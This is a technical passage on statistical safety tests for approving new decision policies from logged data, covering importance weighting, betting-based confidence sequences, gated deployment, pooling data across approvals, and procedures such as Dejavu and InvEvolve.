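The linear model also lets the team predict the cost of an action that the behavior policy never took, if the action's description resembles those of other actions. But the guarantee then depends on the model being exactly right, which importance weighting doesn't require. The linear version is therefore a weaker basis for a safety test unless the team has good evidence for the model.

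Descriptions can contain thousands of numbers, so it matters how the radius depends on *d*. Chugg and Ramdas call a bound *dimension-free* if it has no separate factor for *d*, although the determinant may still grow with *d*. Suppose *d* is 1,000, and the data have a variation of 100ρ in each of 20 directions and 0.001ρ in each of the other 980. The logarithm of the determinant is then about 93. If the variation were 100ρ in all 1,000 directions, the logarithm would be about 4,600.

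The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues was already dimension-free in this sense, but earlier published bounds that used the noise variance were not. In *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (2025), Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub remove the separate factor by splitting the data into directions with high and low variation and bounding each part differently. They apply the result to logistic models, which suit yes-or-no harms better than linear models do. Chugg and Ramdas use another method, which also gives the first dimension-free, self-normalized empirical Bernstein bound for vectors.

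A test of a single average cost has *d* = 1, so there is no dependence on dimension to remove. The bound that Chugg and Ramdas prove for the simplest case then reduces to the normal mixture formula. The main theorem of Akhavan and colleagues has large constants, which they say can be made much smaller. With the stated constants and ρ = 50, the theorem gives a radius of about 0.44 for the weighted costs in the running example.

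## Testing while the data arrive: confidence sequences built by betting

So far, the tester has run every test of the running example after episode 2,000. A *confidence sequence* lets the tester check the bound after every episode and approve the candidate as soon as the bound falls below the limit. It is a series of confidence intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so it stays valid at a *stopping time*, a sample size chosen by looking at the data so far. The bounds with a fixed λ in the last two sections have this property too, but bounds built by betting are usually tighter, and one version doesn't require knowing the largest weight.

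### A bettor against every possible cost

Imagine one bettor for each possible value $c$ of the candidate's expected cost. Each starts with one dollar and bets that the true cost is lower than $c$. The bets use the mirrored outcome $Y_t = W_t(1-C_t)$, which has expected value $1-\mu$ given the history, where $\mu$ is the true cost. After $n$ episodes, the bettor against $c$ has

$$K_n(c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\Big(1 + \lambda_t\big(Y_t - (1-c)\big)\Big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t < \frac{1}{1-c}.$$

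The stake $\lambda_t$ must be predictable, meaning that it depends only on data from before episode $t$. The upper bound after $n$ episodes is the largest $c$ whose bettor still has less than $1/\delta$ dollars, or 20 dollars when the error probability $\delta$ is 5%.

The proof takes three steps:

1. $Y_t$ is never negative, so each factor is at least $1-\lambda_t(1-c)$, which is above zero. No bettor can go into debt.
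2. At $c=\mu$, the expected value of $Y_t-(1-c)$ given the history is zero. The stake is already fixed at that point, so each factor has expected value 1 and the wealth is a nonnegative martingale.
3. By Ville's inequality, the bettor against the true cost ever reaches $1/\delta$ dollars with probability at most $\delta$. The upper bound can fall below $\mu$ only if that happens.

A safety test needs only the bettor who bets against the limit of 0.05, and it approves the candidate when that bettor's wealth reaches 20 dollars. If the candidate's true cost is above 0.05, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the wealth is a supermartingale and the chance of ever wrongly approving the candidate is at most 5%.

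### Three episodes by hand

Suppose the first policy is running and every bettor uses a stake of 0.5. The bettor against 0.05 compares each mirrored outcome with 0.95.

| Episode | What happened | Mirrored outcome | Wealth against 0.05 | Wealth against 0.50 | Wealth against 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, harmless | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | B, harmless | 3 | 1.57 | 2.25 | 2.94 |
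| 3 | B, harmful | 0 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 2.79 |

In the fourth column, the three factors are 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.95) = 0.775, 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 0.95) = 2.025 and 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.95) = 0.525. No bettor has close to 20 dollars, so the three episodes do not rule out any value. The bettors against high costs are ahead, as expected when two of the three episodes were harmless.

The first episode shows the drawback of mirroring. Although the episode was harmless, the bettor against 0.05 lost money because A's weight of 0.5 is below 0.95.

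### Why no largest weight is needed

A harmful episode has a mirrored outcome of zero whatever its weight, so with a stake of 0.5 the bettor against 0.05 loses at most 47.5% of its wealth. Large weights can only add to the wealth. If the first policy took B just 1% of the time, one harmless use of B would have a weight of 60 and multiply the wealth by 30.5, which could be enough to approve the candidate. Such episodes are rare, and the 5% limit on the chance of approving an unsafe candidate already accounts for them.

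Bets on the weighted costs themselves use the factor $1+\lambda_t(c-W_tC_t)$ and do require knowing the largest weight. With a stake of 0.138 and a weight of 60, one harmful episode would make the factor −7.3. The bettor's wealth would then be negative, and Ville's inequality requires nonnegative wealth.

When the largest weight is known, as in the running example, direct bets are much faster. The next table shows how many episodes the bettor against 0.05 needs to reach 20 dollars, using the best constant stake and assuming that the logarithm of the wealth grows at its expected rate:

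| Behavior policy | Direct weighted costs | Mirrored outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | about 2,000 | about 18,000 |
| Second policy | about 860 | about 1,340 |

If the second policy takes over after episode 1,000 and the tester then adjusts the stake, direct betting typically approves the candidate at about episode 1,430.

The gain over the empirical Bernstein bound at a fixed sample size is smaller. That bound replaces each betting factor with a smaller closed-form expression. With the earlier λ of 0.138, keeping the exact factors reduces the radius after a pass from 0.0161 to 0.0157. For mirrored outcomes, the radius falls from 0.042 to 0.038.

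### Choosing the stakes

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas give a simple staking rule in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. Let $g_i$ be the gain per unit staked in episode $i$, scaled so that it is never below −1. For mirrored outcomes and a limit of 0.05, $g_i = Y_i - 0.95$. The next stake is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{G}{G+Q}, \qquad G=\sum_{i<t} g_i, \quad Q=\sum_{i<t} g_i^2,$$

or zero if $G$ is negative. This is the stake that would have maximized a lower bound on the logarithm of the wealth over the episodes so far. After the three episodes above, $G$ is 0.65 and $Q$ is 5.31, so the rule stakes 0.11 on the fourth.

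With direct bets, the rule needs a cap on the stake when harm is rare. Until the first harm appears, $Q$ is tiny, so the rule sets the stake close to the maximum allowed. The first harmful use of B then destroys 98% of the wealth. For their main method, Karampatziakis and colleagues restrict stakes so that no single outcome can remove more than half the wealth, and the same cap works here. Under the first policy, the cap allows direct stakes of up to 0.17, and the best constant stake is 0.14. After 1,000 typical episodes, the rule also gives 0.14.

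Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest a staking rule that depends only on the estimated variance. It replaces $n$ with $t\ln(1+t)$ in the previous section's formula for $\lambda_t$, so the stake shrinks as data accumulate and the rule doesn't require a planned sample size. They cap the stake at a fraction, between a quarter and three quarters, of the largest one permitted. They point out that no staking rule is best in every situation.

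A poorly chosen stake widens the bound or delays approval, but it never raises the error probability. Under the first policy with direct bets, staking half the best amount delays approval from about 2,000 episodes to about 2,900. Staking twice the best amount is far worse, because the wealth tends to shrink and the test may never approve a safe candidate. A tester who is unsure of the best stake should therefore stake too little rather than too much.

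*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, instead uses the *Online Newton Step*, a general-purpose learning algorithm, to adjust the stake after each outcome. This removes the largest-weight factor that multiplies the radius in Hoeffding-type bounds. Karampatziakis and colleagues had considered the same algorithm but found no efficient way to track the wealth for every possible value at once. A safety test with one cost limit avoids this problem because it has only one bettor to track.

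### From one fixed behavior policy to a changing one

Karampatziakis and colleagues assume that one fixed behavior policy collected all the data and that the observations are i.i.d. An approval loop satisfies neither assumption. But their proof uses the fixed policy only to show that the weighted outcome has the right expected value given the past.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore let the behavior policy depend on the whole history and divide by the probability that applied in each episode. They also replace the i.i.d. assumption with the weaker assumption that the candidate's expected reward given the history is constant. The formula for the bound stays the same and the proof barely changes. In the running example, the mirrored outcome has an expected value of 0.968 whichever policy won the interim test, so the second step of the proof holds in every episode. Their theorem also covers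 doubly robust outcomes, but the maximum stake is smaller because those outcomes can be negative.

The requirement of a constant value still matters, because this bound missed the true average when the value jumped in the simulation described earlier. The test against a fixed limit is somewhat more robust, since it keeps its 5% guarantee for any candidate whose expected cost is above 0.05 in every episode, even if that cost varies. The guarantee does not cover a candidate that is safe at first and becomes unsafe later, because the bettor may already have reached 20 dollars by then.

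Waudby-Smith and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to systems whose actions change the situations that follow. For episodes with several decisions, the tester therefore still has to use the product of the weights.

### Coverage and running time

To check coverage, Karampatziakis and colleagues simulated 1,000 sequences of 100,000 samples, each sequence from a different distribution. The weights were 0, 0.5, 2 or 100, and the rewards 0 or 1. They compared the simple rule above with a main method called MOPE, which also bets on whether the weights average 1. With nominal 95% intervals, MOPE's coverage approached 95% from above as samples accumulated, while the simple rule's coverage stayed higher than necessary.

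Coverage close to the nominal level is a good sign, because a method that almost never errs usually doesn't make full use of the data. The second bet helps because chance variation in the weights also shifts the weighted rewards. But MOPE can be used only if the largest weight is known.

On 500,000 samples, MOPE took 32 seconds and the simple rule took 14.5, so computing time is no obstacle to checking after every episode. MOPE gave narrower intervals than the simple rule. A version that chose separate stakes for each of 200 possible values took almost three hours, and its intervals were noticeably narrower only in the hardest of four test environments.

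All these data came from fixed distributions. The results support the staking rules, but the guarantee for changing policies rests on the later proof.

### Gated deployment

In the gated deployment mentioned at the start, the candidate replaces the current policy once a confidence sequence shows that the candidate is better. If the sequence shows that the candidate is worse, the operator discards it before any user has interacted with it.

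Karampatziakis and colleagues tried this on a large set of handwritten digit images. The action was to name the digit, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer. The current policy was a simple linear classifier that chose a digit at random in a tenth of cases, which kept every weight at 100 or below. The candidate, a more flexible classifier, had an expected reward about 0.17 higher. By these figures, the current policy's random choices account for roughly 0.07 of that gap.

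At a 1% error probability, the method accepted the candidate after 657 samples, none of which the candidate had handled. An A/B test, which splits users between the two policies, needed 440 samples with a comparable confidence sequence, and the candidate handled half of them. Testing off-policy therefore took about 50% more data, which is reasonable when harms are rare and serious, because a bad candidate would have harmed no one during the test.

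The behavior policy did not change during the experiment, and the reported bounds are averages over only five runs. The experiment covers a single upgrade with a large improvement. It does not show how the method performs over a series of approvals in which each result determines which policy collects the next data.

### Testing the difference from the current policy

The running example compares one policy with a fixed limit, but gated deployment compares two policies. A tester could compute a separate bound for each policy and split the error probability equally between them, but betting directly on the difference between the policies is far more efficient. Both policies' estimates use the same episodes, so much of the noise cancels in the difference.

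Suppose the second policy is running and the operator will accept a candidate that is at most 0.005 more harmful. The true difference is 0.002. A harmful episode contributes its weight, 0.8 or 1.2, to the candidate's estimated cost, but only −0.2 or 0.2 to the estimated difference. The approximate number of episodes needed is:

| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds for the two policies | 100,000 |
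| Direct bet on the difference | 930 |
| Bet on the difference without a known largest weight | 26,000 |

The last row uses a construction by Waudby-Smith and colleagues. In terms of costs, the bet is on $W_t(1-C_t) - (1 - W'_tC_t)$, where $W'_t$ is the weight for the current policy. This quantity is never below −1, and its expected value is the current policy's cost minus the candidate's.

The weight $W'_t$ matters in an approval loop because the policy collecting the data changes. Karampatziakis and colleagues treat the raw rewards as the current policy's rewards, which is correct only while one policy collects all the data. In the running example, the raw costs from the first half describe the first policy. To compare the candidate with the second policy on those episodes, the tester must reweight the costs for the second policy as well as for the candidate. The second policy's weights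 are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B.

A test of differences can also let harm build up over successive approvals. If each approval may add 0.005 to the harm rate, ten may add 0.05, even though each policy passed a valid test. The operator can prevent this by also keeping an absolute limit on the harm rate, or by always comparing new policies with the original one.

### Bounds for a single planned look

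A team that will test only once can use the same construction with stakes tuned to the planned sample size. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that the team can then report the smallest upper bound found at any sample size up to the planned one, because all these bounds hold simultaneously. In their simulations of 90% intervals, this betting interval was narrower than their closed-form one, which was much narrower than the 2015 bound of Thomas and co-authors.

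For a fixed batch, Karampatziakis and colleagues also suggest shuffling the data several times and averaging the resulting wealth. This is valid for i.i.d. data but not for an approval loop, where the bets must follow the order in which the episodes happened. If episode 1,500 came before episode 300 in the shuffled order, the behavior policy for episode 1,500 would already carry information about the outcome of episode 300 before the bettor had bet on it.

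### The price of validity at all times

For a single planned look, the normal approximation puts the 95% upper bound 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. A betting bound tuned to the same sample size sits about 2.45 standard errors above it, so matching the normal bound's margin takes 2.2 times as much data. The betting bound is looser partly because its guarantee holds exactly at finite sample sizes and partly because it remains valid whenever one looks. A bound that stays reasonably tight at every sample size, such as the gamma mixture, is looser still at the planned sample size.

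Hait reports a simulated comparison of two systems. A single test with known variances needed 176 observations for a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Confidence sequences that allowed continuous monitoring stopped after a median of 765 or 965 observations, depending on how the evaluator sampled. Hait cautions against attributing the whole gap to continuous monitoring, because the methods also differ in other ways.

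When the candidate is clearly safe, early stopping can make up for the extra data that continuous monitoring needs. The policy "always A" has a harm rate of 0.02. With data from the first policy and a well-chosen stake, the bettor against a harm rate of 0.05 typically reaches 20 dollars after about 310 episodes. A team with a fixed plan would have waited for all 2,000. For a candidate near the limit, continuous monitoring mostly just increases the amount of data needed.

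### Several candidates and several groups

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) extends these methods to a list of candidates fixed in advance, again with a behavior policy that may depend on the history. The analyst divides $\delta$ equally among the candidates' confidence sequences and drops a candidate once its upper bound on reward falls below another's lower bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this procedure never drops the best candidate. The number of observations needed to identify the best candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with the inverse square of the gap between the best two, so halving the gap requires about four times as much data. This rate assumes that the weights do not become increasingly unstable, for example because every action keeps some minimum probability.

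The same split works for the safety test, where each of ten candidates' bettors must reach 200 dollars instead of 20.

When data come from several groups of users or tasks, the tester can pool all observations into one bound on the overall average, or keep a separate bound for each group and combine them. Hait compared the two designs on published test results for language models, covering 57 school and professional subjects. Both designs used empirical Bernstein confidence sequences to establish which of two models was better overall. For three ways of weighting the subjects, the pooled design stopped after a median of 305 comparisons, while the best design with separate bounds needed between about 24,000 and 30,000.

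The gap is so large because 57 separate bounds each get a fifty-seventh of the error probability, and their radii then add up. In a symmetric case, Hait's formula for the penalty implies about 120 times as much data, not far from the 79 to 100 times observed. In a simulation with four groups, the ratio was only about five or six. Hait's comparison omits sharper methods that can combine evidence across groups without a separate interval for each. The result therefore measures the extra data needed for 57 simultaneous guarantees, which a team should use only if it needs to report on every group.

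A safety test may instead have to show that the candidate is safe for each of several possible user populations. Each population's test can use the full δ, because approving a candidate that is unsafe for one population requires that population's test to pass, which happens with probability at most δ. In Hait's replay, confirming the better model under all three weightings took a median of 285 comparisons, while confirming it under a single weighting took 185 to 205. Reporting a valid interval for each weighting took 445.

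### Use in production software

Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine learning toolkit, includes a rule much like gated deployment. According to its documentation page *Epsilon Decay (Nonstationary Exploration)*, a champion model makes the decisions while several challengers run in parallel. The software computes a confidence sequence for each model and promotes a challenger when its lower bound exceeds the champion's upper bound. Comparing two separate bounds is valid but needs more data than testing the difference directly. If the challengers keep learning during the comparison, the bounds describe their average performance over that period, not the performance of the version that is promoted.

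Taymanov's *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer* describes the toolkit as widely used in industry and as the basis of Personalizer, a Microsoft service that selects content for individual users. This is good evidence that companies run the toolkit in production, but only indirect evidence that they use confidence sequences to approve new policies.

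## Discarding or pooling old data across a series of approvals

When a new policy takes over, the operator can empty the test log or keep adding to it. If the operator empties it, a single policy collects all the data for the next test. Those data are i.i.d. given the history, and the developer may train the candidate on everything collected before the approval. Pooling keeps the old episodes as evidence but requires a martingale bound, and the developer must have fixed the candidate before the first pooled episode.

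The running example allows both methods because its candidate existed before episode 1. If the second policy passes its interim test, the tester can either discard the first 1,000 episodes or pool all 2,000.

### What the old episodes are worth

This table gives the radius for each choice. The first two rows assume the tester knew in advance that the second policy would pass.

| Bound | Newer 1,000 episodes alone | All 2,000, equal influence | All 2,000, more influence for newer ones |
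|---|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | 0.046 | 0.0625 | 0.043 |
| Freedman with the true variances | 0.0153 | 0.0133 | 0.0126 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0168 | 0.0161 | 0.0137 |

Adding the old episodes with equal influence makes the Azuma–Hoeffding bound worse. The radius is roughly proportional to the square root of the total noise, divided by the number of episodes. Doubling the number of episodes therefore helps only if the total noise grows less than fourfold, so an old episode must be less than three times as noisy as a new one. Azuma–Hoeffding measures noise by the squared range, which is 6.25 times as large under the first policy, while Freedman's inequality uses the variance, which is only 2.2 times as large.

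If each episode's influence is inversely proportional to its noise, including old data no longer weakens the test. The 1,000 old episodes are then worth about 160 new ones under Azuma–Hoeffding and about 460 under Freedman's inequality. The tester may set the larger influence after the interim verdict, because that influence applies only to later episodes.

Under the empirical Bernstein bound, the candidate passes a little under 60% of the time with the newer episodes alone and about three-quarters of the time with the best pooled version. To get the same radius without the old data, the tester would need about 430 more episodes from the second policy.

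Old data lose value faster when policies change quickly. Suppose all batches are the same size and each approval makes earlier episodes 2.2 times noisier. All the older batches together are then worth less than one new batch, however long the series. If each approval adds only 10% to the noise, the older batches can be worth up to ten new ones. Pooling is therefore most useful in a loop that makes many small updates.

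The advantage of discarding old data from the safety test is that the developer can use it to choose the candidate. A lack of independence is not in itself a reason to discard the data, because the martingale version of the empirical Bernstein bound doesn't require independence and is tighter than the Maurer–Pontil bound, which does.

### Pooling when the data also choose the candidate

Most approval loops need to let each candidate depend on earlier data, because they train it on recent data or start from the policy that last passed. A bound that holds for all possible candidates simultaneously would let them pool old data as well.

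Haddouche and Sakhi (2025) prove such a bound in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*. They weight each episode by dividing by the probabilities that its behavior policy gave to the actions taken, shrink large weights with a logarithm, and use Ville's inequality to make the bound hold after every batch. They treat a policy as a random mixture of fixed rules, such as "always A" and "always B". They replace the $\ln K$ term for a list of $K$ candidates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen mixture is from a reference mixture fixed before the data arrive.

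In the running example, with the first policy as the reference, the divergence adds only 0.38 to the usual $\ln(1/\delta)$ of 3.0. But the theorem bounds rewards from below, so a test of rare harms has to use mirrored outcomes. With two batches of 1,000 and the best smoothing parameter, the radius after a pass is about 0.091, compared with 0.042 for the mirrored empirical Bernstein bound. Both are too large for a cost limit of 0.05. In Haddouche and Sakhi's experiments, which measured learning, the method substantially outperformed single-batch methods when policies were updated in sequence.

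### Dejavu: a full approval procedure

Tangri and Calliess call their repeated test Dejavu and designed it for robot controllers and similar systems. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a candidate in a simulator, starting from the current policy and penalizing large departures from it, then freezes the candidate.
2. The test applies per-decision weights to the stored episodes and computes an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost by betting. If the bound is already below the limit, the candidate passes without any new data.
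3. Otherwise the current policy collects more episodes, 32 or 64 at a time in the experiments, and the test updates the bound after each group.
4. If the candidate passes, it takes over and the operator empties the log.
5. If the candidate fails, the current policy stays and the next candidate inherits the log.

The test also stops early if the bettor's wealth seems unlikely to reach its target before the data allowance runs out. Stopping by mistake rejects a good candidate but doesn't make the system less safe. Because the chance of an error grows with the number of tests, Dejavu divides a total error probability, 7.5% in the experiments, among all the tests it might run.

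The operator has to empty the log after each approval, even though candidates come from a simulator. Each candidate starts from the current policy, which old test data helped choose, so keeping the log would create the same dependence as in DAEDALUS2.

### Why each test is valid given the past

With a new log, the argument is the same as for testing one batch at a time. The current policy's episodes are i.i.d. given everything that happened before it took over. If the candidate is also fixed, the probability that the betting bound fails is at most the test's error probability. This holds for every possible past, so it also holds on average over pasts.

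Reusing the log after a refusal requires more care. The paper's theorem for a single test conditions on all data from before that test. If the log is inherited, those data include the episodes the test is about to use, so the episodes are no longer random. Tangri and Calliess's proof for the whole series avoids this by conditioning on the moment the current policy took over and on the simulator's random numbers. Together these fix in advance every candidate the simulator will produce while that policy runs.

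### The assumptions and the weight cap

The guarantee rests on four stated assumptions:

- The cost of each step has a known upper limit.
- The product of the weights never exceeds a known cap.
- The developer never uses production data or test results from the current policy to train or choose a candidate.
- The initial policy is safe, or has passed a test on its own episodes. The experiments allow an error probability of 2.5% for that test.

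The simulator doesn't have to be accurate. A poor one produces candidates that need more data to pass or never pass, but it doesn't raise the chance of approving an unsafe candidate.

The second assumption failed in the experiments. The clipped weights averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three test problems, instead of 1. If the shortfall was the same at every step, the resulting error is provably at most about 20, 8 and 1.3, compared with cost limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. The true error is probably much smaller, because it would reach these values only if every step that lost weight had the maximum cost. The formal guarantee still does not cover these runs, so the evidence for their safety has to come from the measured costs.

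### Experiments on three simulated tasks

Each task has a "production" environment, also simulated, and a training simulator that is deliberately too optimistic:

- In HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Its motors are 10% to 30% stronger in production than in training.
- In PointGoal, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard regions. Its motors are also stronger in production, and its actions take effect one step late.
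- In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with icy tiles. Moves succeed half the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in production.

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods: the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, constrained policy optimization (CPO), and SPiDR. CPO limits the expected violation at each update. SPiDR trains in many varied simulations and penalizes behavior for which the simulations give different results. Tangri and Calliess ran each method 20 times per task and estimated the true cost of the deployed policies on separate production episodes.

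| Method | Training | Test before deployment | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Simulator | Yes | Within the allowed failure rate | Highest of the safe methods |
| 2015 method | A fifth of the production data | Yes | Safe | Hardly any improvement |
| CPO | Production | No | Often over the cost limit | Highest |
| SPiDR | Varied simulators | No | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |

The results support Dejavu as a complete system, but 20 runs are too few to check whether its failure rate stays within the allowed 10%, which includes the initial test. Even 20 runs with no unsafe policies would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

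The comparison with the 2015 method also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better test. The 2015 method made one small update per round, based on 64 production episodes, whereas Dejavu trained each candidate for about 4 million simulated steps. But the 2015 method could use an error probability of 7.5% in every test, while Dejavu had to divide that 7.5% over the whole series. Giving both tests the same candidates would separate the effect of the test from the effect of the candidates.

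SPiDR's results depend on tuning. Tangri and Calliess chose the strength of its penalty separately for each task, using trial runs in production, and did not count those runs in its data use. Dejavu needed no such tuning but used most of its production allowance, on average 9.6 million of 10 million steps in HalfCheetahVelocity.

### Sample efficiency, independent episodes and fixed dynamics

Tangri and Calliess name sample efficiency as Dejavu's main limitation. The wide range of the weighted costs causes a large part of the problem. In HalfCheetahVelocity, the discounted costs of an episode can add up to almost 100 and the weight cap is about 2.7, so one episode could count as much as 272 against a limit of 5. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound on the data a test needs implies that even a candidate that never incurs a cost would need at least 420 episodes on average to pass the first test.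 A candidate with an expected cost of 4 would need at least 2,100, but a single test may collect only 1,024. Doubly robust outcomes could reduce the noise, but they would triple the range in every test, so Dejavu does not use them.

Dejavu also assumes that episodes are independent and that the production environment never changes. Many real systems run continuously without resets, so their data has no clear boundaries between episodes. Changes in the environment are a particular problem after a refusal, because the stored episodes may be out of date by the time the next candidate uses them.

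*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) gives an algorithm for choosing how far back to reuse data when only parts of an environment change. For each situation and action, the algorithm computes confidence sets from increasingly long histories, continuing as long as all the sets have a value in common. Data about an unchanged part therefore remain usable after another part changes.

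This is a learning method, but a safety test would need to allow for changes too small to detect. In the running example, the log has about 200 uses of B from the first half and 500 from the second. With 95% Hoeffding intervals, B's observed harm rate would have to rise by about 16 percentage points before the intervals for the two halves stopped overlapping, so a rise from 4% to 6% would go undetected.

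### Other procedures that screen each update

*SGM* (2025) applies a similar scheme to systems that modify themselves. Each modification needs a statistical certificate that is valid given the past, and the error probabilities add up to a fixed total. The paper warns that a low error rate means little unless one also knows how serious the errors are, how many useful changes the test accepts and how much data it needs.

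In *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data*, a paper on mobile health apps, Ganesaraman (2026) instead pools data across updates, re-estimating a treatment policy after each batch of patient data. With a fixed number of batches, the estimated value of the learned policy is approximately normal when there are many patients, and the confidence intervals had close to their stated coverage in simulations. These results may be enough for estimating a treatment's value, but they do not guarantee a particular error probability for a given number of patients.

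*InvEvolve*, by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to write rules for restocking inventory. It replays each rule on past demand and approves a rule only if a Hoeffding bound shows that it costs no more than a reference rule, with an allowance for changes in demand. Replay needs no importance weights because the stocking rule does not affect demand, but it does require a record of all demand, including sales lost when the shelves were empty.

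Dividing the error probability by the number of comparisons, as InvEvolve does, is not enough, because the language model receives the replay results of earlier rules before writing the next one. Huang and colleagues recognize this, and their proof requires replay data that are fresh given everything known when the model proposes a rule, for example from a separate block of the record. They add that reusing the same data to guide the search and test later rules does not automatically meet this condition.

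The proof does not cover the experiments with synthetic demand, because the model could take up to 60 steps to develop and evaluate rules on a single 100-day record. If the model tried dozens of rules, giving each its own block would leave only a few days of data per rule. The final comparison used the 30 days after that record, which the model had not seen. InvEvolve's rule beat the best of five standard rules in 25 of 30 cases, while the same language model without the special training did so in 13. This is good evidence that the search finds better rules, but the comparison does not test whether the confidence bounds fail as rarely as they should.
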